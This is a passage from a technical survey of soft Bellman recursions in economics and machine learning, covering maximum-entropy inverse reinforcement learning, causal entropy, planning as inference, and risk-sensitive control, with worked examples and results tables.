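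A toy version with two states shows how looking ahead changes behaviour. Running a new engine costs nothing, running a worn one costs 2 a month, and replacing either costs 3. After a month's use a new engine becomes worn with probability ½, and a worn one stays worn. Let λ = 1. A manager who ignores the future (γ = 0) replaces a worn engine 27% of the time. With γ = 0.9 he does so 52% of the time, because a replacement now also saves money later. A manager who ignores the future would also replace 52% of worn engines if replacement cost only 1.92, but he would then replace 13% of new engines each month, compared with 5% for the manager who looks ahead. Choices at different mileages can therefore help a researcher distinguish foresight from low replacement costs, given some assumption about how costs depend on mileage.

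Rust estimated the costs with the nested fixed point algorithm. An inner loop solves the recursion for a given set of costs, and an outer loop adjusts the costs to make Zurcher's actual choices more probable. Rust compared a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 with a factor of zero, the myopic model, and rejected the latter. The p-value was 0.053, which is weaker evidence than the paper's fame suggests. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found discrepancies in how Rust and later archives had processed the data. Correcting them changed the estimates modestly and left the p-values essentially the same.

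### Learning the costs of taxi drivers

Machine learning researchers took up the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning. They wanted to infer a reward function from demonstrations so that a machine could imitate the behaviour. Demonstrations alone don't determine the reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed matching the demonstrator's average features instead. If a learner's routes match a driver's on average in motorway mileage, number of left turns and other features, and cost is a weighted sum of these features, then the learner does as well as the driver whatever the weights are. But many distributions over routes have the same averages.

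Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the distribution with the largest entropy, on the grounds that it expresses no preference beyond the ones the features require. In a deterministic system its form follows from the tilting result. Let the cost of a trajectory be C(τ) = Σ_k θ_k f_k(τ), where f_k counts feature k and θ_k is its weight. Every distribution with the same average features has the same expected cost, so the one that minimises expected cost minus entropy also has the largest entropy. It is

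p(τ) ∝ exp(-C(τ))

The model has no separate temperature, because multiplying λ and all the weights by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged. The weights that match the observed average feature counts also make the observed trajectories most probable. The slope of the average log-likelihood with respect to θ_k is the model's average count of feature k minus the observed count. If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the update lowers the cost of motorways. A backward pass computes the action probabilities, and a forward pass computes how often each road appears in the model's trajectories.

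Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They represented the road network as a deterministic system with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions as actions. The 22 features described road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips, giving each model the start and destination.

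| Model | Average share of route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% | not defined |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | not defined |
| Action-based choice | 77.3% | 50.4% | -7.91 |
| Cheapest route under action-based costs | 77.7% | 50.8% | not defined |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | -6.85 |

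Maximum margin planning chooses weights that make the demonstrated routes score better than all alternatives by a margin. The action-based model also uses a softmax over actions, but it computes Q from the single best route onward rather than from the soft value of all continuations.

The maximum entropy model was significantly better on every measure. Its lead over the best rival in distance matched was only about one percentage point, however, whereas that rival already beat the fastest route by more than five. Most of the gain therefore came from learning drivers' costs at all. The difference in log-probability is larger, since it makes a typical route nearly three times as probable if the logarithms are natural. But Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on a restricted class of reasonably good routes to save time, which would flatter this comparison if they also scored the test routes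 within that class. (Rawat and Rust report the main result as nearly 80% of paths predicted correctly. The figure is an average share of distance, and about half the trips matched almost completely.)

A small example shows where the two softmax models differ. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model gives ½ to the route with its own first road and ¼ to each of the others, because it divides the probability equally at the first junction. Tilting a uniform reference policy would also give ½, ¼ and ¼.

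A later version used more information about each trip, such as the time of day, accidents and congestion, and matched 82.6% of the distance. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues report this result alongside 62% for models that predict each turn from a driver's recent movements and destination.

### A safe action and a gamble

In the taxi model, turning left always leads to the road on the left. For systems where actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues offered an approximation in 2008. They multiplied the exponential weight of each trajectory by the probabilities of its random transitions, assuming that chance has a limited effect on behaviour. Apart from the choice of reference policy, this is the desired trajectory distribution p* with the dynamics included. The combined weight of everything that can follow an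 action is then

exp(-c(s, a)/λ) E[exp(-V(s′)/λ)]

and taking -λ log of this gives the conditioning recursion:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) - λ log E[exp(-V(s′)/λ)]

The name comes from treating exp(-c/λ) as the probability of success at each step, much as in Todorov's duality, and then conditioning on success at every step.

Suppose λ = 1 and an agent has two actions, equally likely by default. The safe one costs 1. The other is a gamble that costs 0 or 4 with equal probability, so it costs 2 on average. Conditioning gives

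Q(gamble) = -log(½·e^0 + ½·e^-4) ≈ 0.675

and the probability of gambling is e^-0.675 / (e^-0.675 + e^-1) ≈ 0.58. The agent prefers the worse action. The fixed-dynamics recursion gives Q(gamble) = 2 and a probability of 0.27.

The error arises because conditioning changes the coin's probabilities. Among trajectories in which the agent gambles, p* gives the good outcome a weight of ½ and the bad one a weight of ½·e^-4, so the good outcome has a probability of 0.98. This is the right probability for inferring how the coin landed after someone gambled and all went well, but the wrong one for deciding whether to gamble, because the coin is still fair. The expected cost is 0.46 under p*, but an agent that follows the resulting policy in the real system has an average cost of 1.58, compared with 1.27 for the fixed-dynamics policy and 1 for always playing safe.

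Lowering the temperature λ makes matters worse:

| Temperature λ | Q(gamble), conditioning | Probability of gambling, conditioning | Probability of gambling, fixed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.480 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.269 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 |

In a deterministic system, a low temperature brings the soft policy close to the best one. With random dynamics, lowering the temperature brings the conditioning recursion toward the cost of the luckiest outcome, however unlikely, and the fixed-dynamics recursion toward the ordinary Bellman equation. Levine calls the conditioning backup optimistic because one very good possible outcome can dominate it even when terrible outcomes are likely. When the next values vary little compared with λ, the conditioning Q is lower than the fixed-dynamics Q by only about Var(V)/(2λ). At λ = 10 this estimate is 0.2, which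 matches the first row.

By the tilting result, the conditioning term also equals

min over q of { E_q[V(s′)] + λ KL(q, P(· | s, a)) }

In the example, the best q makes the good outcome 98% likely, which leaves an expected cost of 0.072 and adds a penalty of 0.603, for the total of 0.675 found above. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) calls this "disconcerting", because the agent appears to accept a penalty in order to ignore the real randomness of the world. In Todorov's class of problems, the controller really can change the outcome probabilities by accepting the penalty, but a gambler has no such control over a fair coin.

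### Uncertainty given only the past

The remedy of 2010 was to change which entropy the model maximises. For a sequence of states S and actions A, the ordinary conditional entropy measures how uncertain each action is to someone who already knows all the states, including later ones. Ziebart and colleagues replaced it with causal entropy, a quantity from the theory of communication channels with feedback:

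H(A ‖ S) = E[ -Σ_t log P(a_t | s_0, ..., s_t, a_0, ..., a_{t-1}) ]

Each term depends only on what has happened by time t. If an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the safe action and the gamble, the causal entropy of the choice is log 2, since nothing beforehand reveals it. The conditional entropy is zero, because the final cost of 0, 1 or 4 shows which action the agent took.

They then maximised the causal entropy over policies, with the dynamics given, subject to matching the observed features. The weights on the features again define a cost, so for fixed weights the problem is to minimise expected cost minus λ times the causal entropy, which can be solved by dynamic programming.

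1. Let V_t(s) be the smallest possible value of the remaining expected cost minus λ times the remaining causal entropy, starting from state s at time t. At the end, V_T(s) = c_T(s).
2. Suppose V_{t+1} is known. After action a in state s, the agent pays c_t(s, a), and chance then selects s′ from P(· | s, a). The agent can do nothing about that selection and receives no entropy for it, so the expected total is Q_t(s, a) = c_t(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)].
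3. The agent now picks action probabilities π to minimise Σ_a π(a) (Q_t(s, a) + λ log π(a)). By the tilting result, π(a) is proportional to exp(-Q_t(s, a)/λ), and the minimum is V_t(s) = -λ log Σ_a exp(-Q_t(s, a)/λ).

The recursions differ in the second step. Conditioning applies a soft minimum to both the random transitions and the agent's actions, while this derivation applies it only to the actions. The agent gains nothing by using the whole history, because future costs and probabilities depend only on the current state. With a reference policy ρ, the divergence of π from ρ replaces the entropy, and the second step stays the same.

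Even with the dynamics fixed, an objective that counts the entropy of the whole trajectory still rewards random outcomes. The coin toss inside the gamble would add a bonus of log 2, which lowers Q(gamble) from 2 to 1.31 and raises the probability of gambling from 27% to 42%. Rawat and Rust describe this bias toward risk as the reason for isolating the randomness of the policy.

Ziebart and colleagues also proved a guarantee for prediction that conditioning lacks. Among policies that use only past information, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss over all behaviours that match the features.

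Ziebart and colleagues compared the causal model with the conditioning model on a simulated game of pursuit and evasion, in which three agents moved around a four-by-four grid. Each agent's attempted moves succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1, and each agent liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. For each of six settings, the models learned from five sequences of 40 steps and predicted a sixth. The causal model consistently predicted the actions better. The test was fair in that neither model generated the data, since the actions were sampled from optimal policies with randomly chosen planning horizons. But the agents planned with the true transition probabilities, so we cannot infer from the result how people treat chance.

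In another test, the demonstrations came from a simulated helicopter that hovered badly. Causal entropy learned costs whose optimal controller performed at least as well as the demonstrations. Maximum margin planning gave poor controllers because no cost function makes such flawed flights optimal.

### Agreement without chance, and linearity with it

If an action always leads to the same next state, E[exp(-V(s′)/λ)] is exp(-V(s′)/λ). The logarithm undoes the exponential, and both recursions become Q = c + V(s′), the deterministic case worked out earlier. They also agree when every possible next state has the same V. Otherwise the conditioning Q is strictly lower, because the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms.

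The desirability z = exp(-V/λ) shows what the correction costs in computation. With a reference policy ρ, the conditioning recursion is

z(s) = Σ_a ρ(a | s) exp(-c(s, a)/λ) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) z(s′)

which is linear in z. In the fixed-dynamics recursion, exp(-E[V]/λ) turns the inner sum into a product:

z(s) = Σ_a ρ(a | s) exp(-c(s, a)/λ) Π_s′ z(s′)^P(s′ | s, a)

One takes the ordinary average of the next desirabilities and the other takes their geometric average. The gamble's two outcomes have desirabilities of 1 and 0.018, with an ordinary average of 0.51 and a geometric average of 0.14. The geometric average is a product of powers, which is not linear, so Todorov's single linear solve and his method of adding solutions together no longer work. The nonlinear recursion must be iterated instead, as in Rust's inner loop.

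### One model with two explanations

Ziebart and colleagues had arrived at Rust's recursion from a different starting point. Kang proves that if the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, and λ = 1, the choice model and the entropy-regularised model have the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution over observed trajectories. The two models therefore cannot be distinguished using any amount of data on states and actions.

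The two fields still disagree about what the randomness is. In the economic model, people act deterministically on information that the researcher lacks. In the machine learning model, the agent directly prefers to randomise, and Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would. They point to a possible answer from Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, who showed in 2015 that a person who must spend effort to learn about the options will choose with softmax probabilities. That result covers a single choice, and extending it to sequences would require tracking what the person has learned so far. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, relates the disagreement to a difference in culture between economists, who want to understand behaviour, and engineers, who want to compute good policies.

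Both fields also inherited the ambiguity about rewards. In the toy version of Zurcher's problem there are four costs to find, one for each action in each state, but behaviour supplies only two numbers, the replacement probabilities for new and worn engines. More generally, for any function h of the state, the costs

c′(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] - h(s)

lead to exactly the same policy as c. Setting h = V gives c′(s, a) = -λ log π(a | s), which fits any behaviour perfectly and explains none of it. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds a similar limit when a soft update is literally a Bayesian posterior. The update then determines how the combined reward and future value differ between actions in a given context, but not their absolute level.

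The ambiguity doesn't affect imitation, but it can cause serious errors in predictions under new conditions. Suppose a manufacturer reduces the monthly probability that a new engine wears out from 0.5 to 0.1. With the true costs and γ = 0.9, the manager's probability of replacing a worn engine rises from 52% to 78%, because a new engine's operating costs now stay low for longer. With the costs c′(s, a) = -λ log π(a | s), the model still predicts 52%.

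Economists usually resolve this by assuming a simple formula for the costs or by treating the cost of one action in each state as known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which Lee and colleagues (2026) set the payoff of quitting for good to zero. They combine this assumption with a neural network that processes the text of each chapter. Alternatively, observing the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the rewards up to a constant.

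Machine learning contributed methods that work at a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust report that Google researchers fitted a route model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. They consider this the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Other methods estimate the required expectations directly from observed transitions, so researchers don't have to specify the dynamics.

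It remains difficult to learn a reward that still works when the dynamics change. In a 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust also describe, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk from demonstrations and then lost the use of two legs. A method that imitates the demonstrated behaviour failed completely, but the robot learned a new way to crawl using a reward from a method that tries to separate the reward from the effects of the dynamics. The proof that this separation works covers only deterministic dynamics and rewards that do not depend on the action.

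## Planning as inference in graphical models, 1996 to 2012, and the control problem it solves

Rust and Ziebart used soft recursions to explain observed behaviour. Other researchers wanted to produce behaviour, and reasoned that if they could pose a control problem as a question about probabilities, statisticians' general-purpose inference algorithms could solve it. The algorithms found good plans, but for years it was unclear which control problem those plans solved.

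### Desired distributions and desired events

In 1996 Miroslav Kárný proposed that a designer specify a desired probability distribution over everything the controlled system does. The controller chooses the policy whose trajectory distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the desired one. Suppose a heater can set a room's average temperature m, draughts add Gaussian noise with variance 4, and the designer wants a Gaussian centred on 20 degrees with variance 1. The divergence is ½(m - 20)² + 0.81. The first term is an ordinary quadratic cost that vanishes at m = 20. The second term remains because the heater cannot reduce the variance from 4 to 1.

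According to Bhole and colleagues, Kárný's solution resembles dynamic programming but takes averages over known distributions instead of a minimum at each state. Mahmoudi Filabadi, Lefebvre and Crevecoeur (2024) point out in *Deterministic Trajectory Optimization through Probabilistic Optimal Control* that his desired distribution did not yet contain a cost. The designer had to write down that distribution directly.

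In 2003, Hagai Attias fixed the starting state, gave the actions a prior distribution, and treated reaching the goal at a chosen time as an observed event. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action. Computer scientists had used inference to choose actions since the 1980s, in diagrams that link decisions to uncertain events. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) explain why those methods did not extend efficiently to long sequences of decisions. Summing over chance events and optimising over actions do not commute, so the algorithm has to alternate between them in the right order.

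### The optimality variable

Most tasks have costs along the way as well as a goal. To include them, one can add a binary variable O_t to every time step, with

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(-c(s_t, a_t)/λ)

Levine calls it an optimality variable. The planner conditions on O_t = 1, or "success", at every step, although no sensor measures O_t. As in Todorov's duality, the costs must be nonnegative, which a designer can ensure by adding a constant to each step's cost. Because the probabilities multiply, a trajectory τ succeeds at every step with probability exp(-C(τ)/λ). With the reference policy ρ as the prior over actions, the posterior over trajectories given success at every step is therefore p*.

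The result is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes over time and produces an observation at each step. Speech recognition and many other fields use such models, and the standard algorithm for them passes "messages" backward along the chain. Each message is the probability of all the observations still to come. Here there are two kinds:

β_t(s, a) = exp(-c(s, a)/λ) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) β_{t+1}(s′)

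β_t(s) = Σ_a ρ(a | s) β_t(s, a)

The first is the probability of success from now on after taking action a in state s, and the second averages it over the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given success is

π(a | s) = ρ(a | s) β_t(s, a) / β_t(s)

Once the current state is known, earlier successes give no further information about the action, so they drop out. If we write β_t(s, a) = exp(-Q/λ) and β_t(s) = exp(-V/λ), the messages become soft Q and V values, and the first equation becomes the conditioning recursion. For the gamble in the previous section, the messages at λ = 1 are 0.51 for gambling and 0.37 for playing safe. These are correct probabilities of success, even though gambling has the higher expected cost.

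Todorov's duality between control and estimation had already equated desirability with the probability of future measurements. The new model represents actions as separate variables, so it applies to any dynamics P(s′ | s, a), including those the controller cannot reshape freely.

### Expectation-maximisation for policies

A single pass of messages improves on the reference policy but does not usually give the policy with the highest probability of success. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables, repeats the calculation. For any trajectory distribution q,

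log p(O = 1; π) = E_q[ log( p(O = 1 | τ) p_π(τ) / q(τ) ) ] + KL(q, p_π(τ | O = 1))

where p_π is the trajectory distribution under policy π. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. The E-step sets q to the posterior over trajectories given success under the current policy. The KL term becomes zero.
2. The M-step chooses the policy that maximises the first term, with q held fixed. The KL term cannot fall below zero, so the probability of success cannot decrease.

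The M-step sets the new policy to the posterior over actions, so each round multiplies π(a | s) by β_t(s, a)/β_t(s), with the messages β_t computed under the current policy.

*Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (Toussaint and Storkey, 2006) applied EM to policies in a different model that avoids the exponential. The model scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and treats each as the probability of a single binary event at the end of a trajectory of random length. If length T has probability (1 - γ)γ^T, the probability of the event is (1 - γ) times the expected discounted reward, so maximising one maximises the other. In the gamble example, a reward of 1 - cost/4 makes the probability of the event 0.75 for the safe action and 0.5 for the gamble. Each round of EM multiplies the odds of gambling by 2/3, and after ten rounds the agent gambles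 less than 2% of the time. *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDP's* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006) extended the method to problems where the agent cannot see the full state.

This version therefore solves the ordinary control problem, but it has to represent trajectories of every length. In stationary problems, one backward chain can cover all the lengths. When the costs or dynamics change over time, Kappen and colleagues estimate that the computation takes T times as long. Toussaint's later work on robots used the exponential model, where one chain of fixed length is enough.

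### Planning a robot's movements

Toussaint (2009) introduced the AICO algorithm in *Robot Trajectory Optimization Using Approximate Inference*. A robot's positions and velocities are continuous, so the messages cannot be computed exactly, and AICO approximates each one by a Gaussian. For linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, it reproduces the classical solution. For other systems, it linearises the dynamics around the current plan and is therefore related to differential dynamic programming, as Toussaint explains in *A Bayesian view on motor control and planning*. He demonstrated AICO on a simulated humanoid with 39 joints.

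In 2021 Watson and Peters, in *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference*, tested a successor called input inference for control, or I2C. It treats the desired trajectory as data. The E-step estimates which states and actions would best reproduce that data, and the M-step adjusts the temperature λ, which AICO had left to the user. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, and to swing up a pole on a cart, with noise and limited force. Watson and Peters ran each finished controller 100 times and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles of its cost, here in thousands:

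| Method | Pendulum | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| I2C, blended feedback | 12.8 to 17.1 | 81.8 to 83.9 |
| I2C, no feedback while planning | 14.0 to 26.8 | 86.9 to 89.8 |
| I2C, full feedback while planning | 19.5 to 22.3 | 121.9 to 123.9 |
| T-PFC, no feedback while planning | 18.1 to 26.3 | 111.3 to 118.6 |
| iLQR, full feedback while planning | 23.3 to 26.5 | 142.2 to 145.8 |

All five planned as though there were no noise. iLQR is the common, simplified form of differential dynamic programming. T-PFC first optimises a fixed sequence of actions, then adds feedback around it.

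Feedback corrects deviations from the current plan, which makes the cost vary less but also counteracts exploration, and the planner ends up with forceful, high-cost movements. The blended version applies feedback only near the planned trajectory. On the cart, inference alone reduced the cost by about 14% compared with iLQR, and blending then removed another third. Blending therefore accounts for more of the gain, but it relies on the distribution over states that inference provides. Versions of I2C that modelled the noise did slightly worse with blended feedback (13.5 to 21.5 and 85.1 to 87.4). Watson and Peters suspect that the approximations become less accurate as uncertainty grows.

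Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues use EM for systems without noise. In these systems, the plan with the highest probability of success is also the lowest-cost plan at any temperature. The random policy is used only for search. It starts broad to help exploration and narrows to a single action per state as the algorithm converges. Related methods also evaluate costs at sampled points, but the user must choose the width of the search, and the results depend strongly on that choice.

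### Stacking blocks and hunting stags

Todorov found the link between control and inference one step at a time, in the Bellman equation, and Kappen and colleagues derived it for whole trajectories. In Todorov's class of problems, where the control cost is the divergence from the passive dynamics, the expected total cost of a trajectory distribution q is KL(q, ψ), where ψ is the passive trajectory distribution multiplied by exp(-state costs). Minimising this cost is an inference problem, so any approximate inference algorithm can be used when the state space is too large for a backward pass. This helps most when the system has many parts that move independently under the passive dynamics and interact only through the costs, such as the joints of an arm or the members of a team.

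Their first task was to stack blocks. The blocks stood in piles at n locations around a ring, and at each step one block could move to a neighbouring location. Under the passive dynamics, moves were random. With four blocks, four locations and eight steps, the planner had to move a tower to the opposite side of the ring. The optimal first move was left or right with equal probability. The most probable plan was to spread the blocks out until each location held one, then rebuild the tower at the goal.

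Kappen and colleagues compared two approximations on larger versions of the problem. Belief propagation, which passes messages as if the network had no loops, found a correct plan in every case with four locations but usually failed to converge with more. The cluster variation method, which handles small groups of variables jointly, took longer but found a correct plan in every test. It also handled 40 blocks at eight locations over 80 steps, with a cost function that favoured uneven piles, though each step took about an hour to compute.

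The block task is weak evidence that such approximations are necessary. The exact inference algorithm needed about 15 gigabytes for four blocks at six locations because it split the state into separate piles. Those blocks have only 126 possible arrangements, so a plain backward recursion over whole arrangements would solve that case almost instantly. Even 40 blocks at eight locations have about 63 million arrangements, which a modern computer can handle.

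The second task is a hunt in which hunters move on a grid and must end at an animal's position. A hare is worth 2 to a hunter who catches it alone, and a stag is worth 10 in total but needs at least two hunters. Ten hunters and 400 positions give about 10^26 joint states. Kappen and colleagues rewrote the reward as a chain of small factors that count the hunters at each stag, which let belief propagation solve the problem.

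Every hunter went for a hare at λ = 10, but at λ = 0.1 they paired up to catch stags, except for a few who were too far away. Two random walkers rarely arrive at the same stag, so coordination carries a large divergence penalty, which is worth incurring only when the temperature λ is low. The change happened around λ = 1 and was sharper with more hunters, much like a phase transition. Belief propagation needed more iterations as λ fell, and sometimes did not converge within 500. A single planner directs all the hunters, so none of them has to guess what the others will do, unlike in the game about trust that the task is named after.

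### Two nearest policies

Todorov's controller can produce p* exactly. With actions and fixed random dynamics, usually no policy can, because p* also makes the chance events more favourable. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, point out that this happens even in a single step with Gaussian noise. If the noise has variance 1 and the cost is ½x² with λ = 1, tilting reduces the variance of the next state to ½, whereas the control can only shift its mean. (In path integral control this mismatch disappears as the time steps shrink.)

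The planner must therefore choose the achievable distribution p_π nearest to p*, and "nearest" has two meanings because KL divergence is not symmetric. Neumann (2011), in *Variational Inference for Policy Search in changing Situations*, compared them for choosing policies:

- The I-projection minimises KL(p_π, p*). It penalises a policy heavily for doing anything that p* makes improbable.
- The M-projection minimises KL(p*, p_π). It penalises a policy heavily for rarely doing something that p* makes probable.

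A cannon shows how the two projections differ. Without wind, shots at 30 and 60 degrees land at the same distance. If both hit the target and the policy is a Gaussian over angles, the I-projection centres on one of them. The M-projection has to cover both, so it centres on 45 degrees, which overshoots the target by 15%. In Neumann's experiment, the policy chose the angle and speed of a simulated cannon to hit targets at various distances in varying wind. Learning with the I-projection was faster and produced a better final policy. Neumann calls the I-projection's policies "cost-averse" and the M-projection's "reward-attracted".

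The cause of the mismatch in his experiment was the Gaussian policy, which cannot have two peaks. With random dynamics the projections differ even if the policy can take any form. By the tilting result, the I-projection satisfies

λ KL(p_π, p*) = E_π[C] + λ KL(p_π, p) + λ log Z

where p is the trajectory distribution under the reference policy. The last term is constant, and the dynamics cancel in the middle one. Minimising KL(p_π, p*) is therefore entropy-regularised control, and its solution is the fixed-dynamics recursion that Ziebart and colleagues had derived from causal entropy.

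For the M-projection, only one part of the divergence depends on the policy:

KL(p*, p_π) = constant - E_p*[ Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t) ]

In each state, the best π(a | s) is the probability that p* gives to the action. The M-projection therefore returns the same policy as exact conditioning, including its optimism about chance. It keeps the action probabilities of p* but not its favorable transition probabilities.

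Levine's tutorial recommends the I-projection and explains it as variational inference, the standard approach of replacing an intractable posterior with the best member of a simpler family. Here the family consists of all trajectory distributions with the true starting state and the true dynamics, so only the policy can vary. Variational inference maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the observations. In terms of costs, the bound reads

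-λ log p(O = 1) ≤ E_π[C] + λ KL(p_π, p)

and the gap between the sides is λ KL(p_π, p*). If the dynamics are deterministic, the best policy closes the gap, and exact and variational inference agree. For the gamble at λ = 1, the left side is 0.82, but the best policy achieves only 1.38. The difference of 0.56 is the part of p* that consists of good luck.

In *Variational Dynamic Programming for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Lambert, Bonnabel and Bach (2024) keep the dynamics fixed but also reward the entropy of the next state to encourage exploration. This restores the bonus for random outcomes that causal entropy leaves out. For linear dynamics with fixed Gaussian noise, every action has equally unpredictable results, so the average control is the classical control.

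### Risk-sensitive control

The conditioning policy is optimistic, but optimism alone does not define a control problem. A suitable one already existed. In 1973 David Jacobson had studied controllers that minimise the expected exponential of the cost. In a convenient form, the objective is

J_θ = (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)]

For small θ, J is approximately E[C] + (θ/2)·Var(C). A positive θ penalises variation in cost and makes the controller risk-averse, while a negative θ rewards variation and makes it risk-seeking. As θ approaches 0, J approaches the expected cost. The gamble that costs 0 or 4 with equal probability has a J of 3.33 at θ = 1, 2 at θ = 0, and 0.675 at θ = -1. A sure cost of 1 has a J of 1 at every θ.

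Jacobson solved the case of linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. In the risk-sensitive version, unlike the ordinary one, the size of the noise affects the best control. If the cost-to-go after the next step is ½wx² and the noise in that step has variance ν, the controller behaves as if the curvature were

w / (1 - θwν)

instead of w. With w = 1 and ν = 0.5, the effective curvature is 0.67 at θ = -1 and 2 at θ = 1. A risk-averse controller thus corrects errors more strongly, and a risk-seeking one corrects them less. At θ = 2 the denominator reaches zero. The expected exponential is then infinite whatever the controller does, so there is a limit to how risk-averse such a controller can be.

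In the inference formulation, the probability of success under a policy is E_π[exp(-C/λ)], so maximising it is the same as minimising J_θ with θ = -1/λ. EM in the exponential model therefore solves a risk-seeking control problem, and lowering the temperature λ makes the controller more risk-seeking.

### Repeating the projection

Neither projection yields an ordinary optimal policy after one round, because the divergence from the reference policy still affects the solution. Rawlik and colleagues studied repeating the calculation, using each round's policy as the reference for the next.

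For the I-projection, the expected cost can never rise. The penalised cost E_π[C] + λ KL(p_π, p_old) is at least as large as the expected cost and equals it at the old policy. Minimising the penalised cost therefore finds a policy at least as cheap as the old one. Rawlik and colleagues also prove that the expected cost converges to the lowest possible value, provided the first policy gives every action some probability. After N rounds the excess is at most

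λ KL(p_best, p_first) / N

where p_best and p_first are the trajectory distributions of the best policy and of the first one. For 50 steps with four actions, a uniform first policy and λ = 1, the bound is 69/N, though convergence is often much faster. The method thus solves the classical problem even if λ never goes to zero.

Repeating the M-projection is EM, since each round uses the posterior over actions as the next policy. Rawlik and colleagues stated in 2012 that it leads to the risk-seeking policy. According to Bhole and colleagues, Tom Lefebvre completed the account in 2024 by showing that the M-projection recovers the conditioning policy and that its repetition converges to risk-seeking control. For the gamble at λ = 1, starting from an even choice, the probability of gambling develops as follows:

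| Rounds | Repeated I-projection | Repeated M-projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.96 |

With repeated M-projection, the agent ends up always playing safe if the temperature λ is above about 1.64 and always gambling if it is below, because J_θ ranks the two actions differently on either side of that value. Repeated I-projection leads to the safe action at any temperature. In a deterministic system the two methods coincide, and N rounds at temperature λ give the same policy as one round at λ/N.

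Rawlik and colleagues tested how the temperature affected control of a simulated cart and pole. They approximated the conditioning policy with an extended Kalman smoother, varied 1/λ from about 0.00001 to 10, and estimated the mean and variance of the cost from 1,000 runs at each setting. The variance increased substantially as 1/λ rose, as one would expect from a risk-seeking controller. At 1/λ = 1, which corresponds to AICO, the results differed markedly from classical control. Near the low end, they were similar to those of a standard planner. The results also clarified that AICO's most probable controls in a noisy system are approximately risk-seeking.

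They also turned the repeated I-projection into a learning method that needs only observed transitions. On a grid where moves succeeded with probability 0.8, it reached the same accuracy as Q-learning with fewer samples. In a pole-balancing task, it learned to stabilise the pole within 400 attempts from an uninformed start, which policy gradient methods could not do reliably. When both started from a policy that already worked, they differed only in speed and final cost.

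### Separate temperatures for actions and chance

Bhole and colleagues (2025) place these problems in a single framework. The planner chooses a policy π and also an imaginary version P̃ of the dynamics, and the total cost contains a penalty for each:

E[C] + λ_π KL(π, ρ) + λ_d KL(P̃, P)

Both divergences are sums over the steps of the trajectory. The policy temperature λ_π is positive. If the dynamics temperature λ_d is positive too, the planner picks favourable dynamics, as in exact conditioning. If λ_d is negative, an imaginary opponent picks unfavourable ones to maximise the total, and the resulting policy is cautious. The real system keeps its true dynamics in either case. Applying the tilting result to each choice gives

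Q(s, a) = c(s, a) - λ_d log E[exp(-V(s′)/λ_d)]

V(s) = -λ_π log Σ_a ρ(a | s) exp(-Q(s, a)/λ_π)

If we call the second term of Q a soft average of V, the framework recovers these cases:

| Control problem | V, from the actions | Q, from the next states |
|---|---|---|
| Classical stochastic control | minimum of Q | c + ordinary average of V |
| Risk-sensitive control | minimum of Q | c + soft average of V |
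| Entropy-regularised control (I-projection) | soft minimum of Q | c + ordinary average of V |
| Entropy-regularised risk-sensitive control | soft minimum of Q | c + soft average of V |
| Exact conditioning (M-projection) | soft minimum of Q | c + soft average of V at the same temperature |

Setting λ_π = 0 gives an ordinary minimum, and an infinite λ_d gives an ordinary average. With deterministic dynamics, λ_d makes no difference because any change to the dynamics would incur an infinite penalty. For the gamble with λ_π = 1, an opponent with λ_d = -1 makes the bad outcome 98% likely, and the probability of gambling falls to 0.09. Engineers use the same idea in distributionally robust control, but they plan for the worst dynamics within a fixed KL divergence of a model, whereas here a penalty replaces the fixed limit.

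Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, had found much the same family by another route. They kept the true dynamics and changed the measure of distance. The Rényi divergence of order 1 + η is

D(p_π, p*) = (1/η) log E_π[ (p_π(τ)/p*(τ))^η ]

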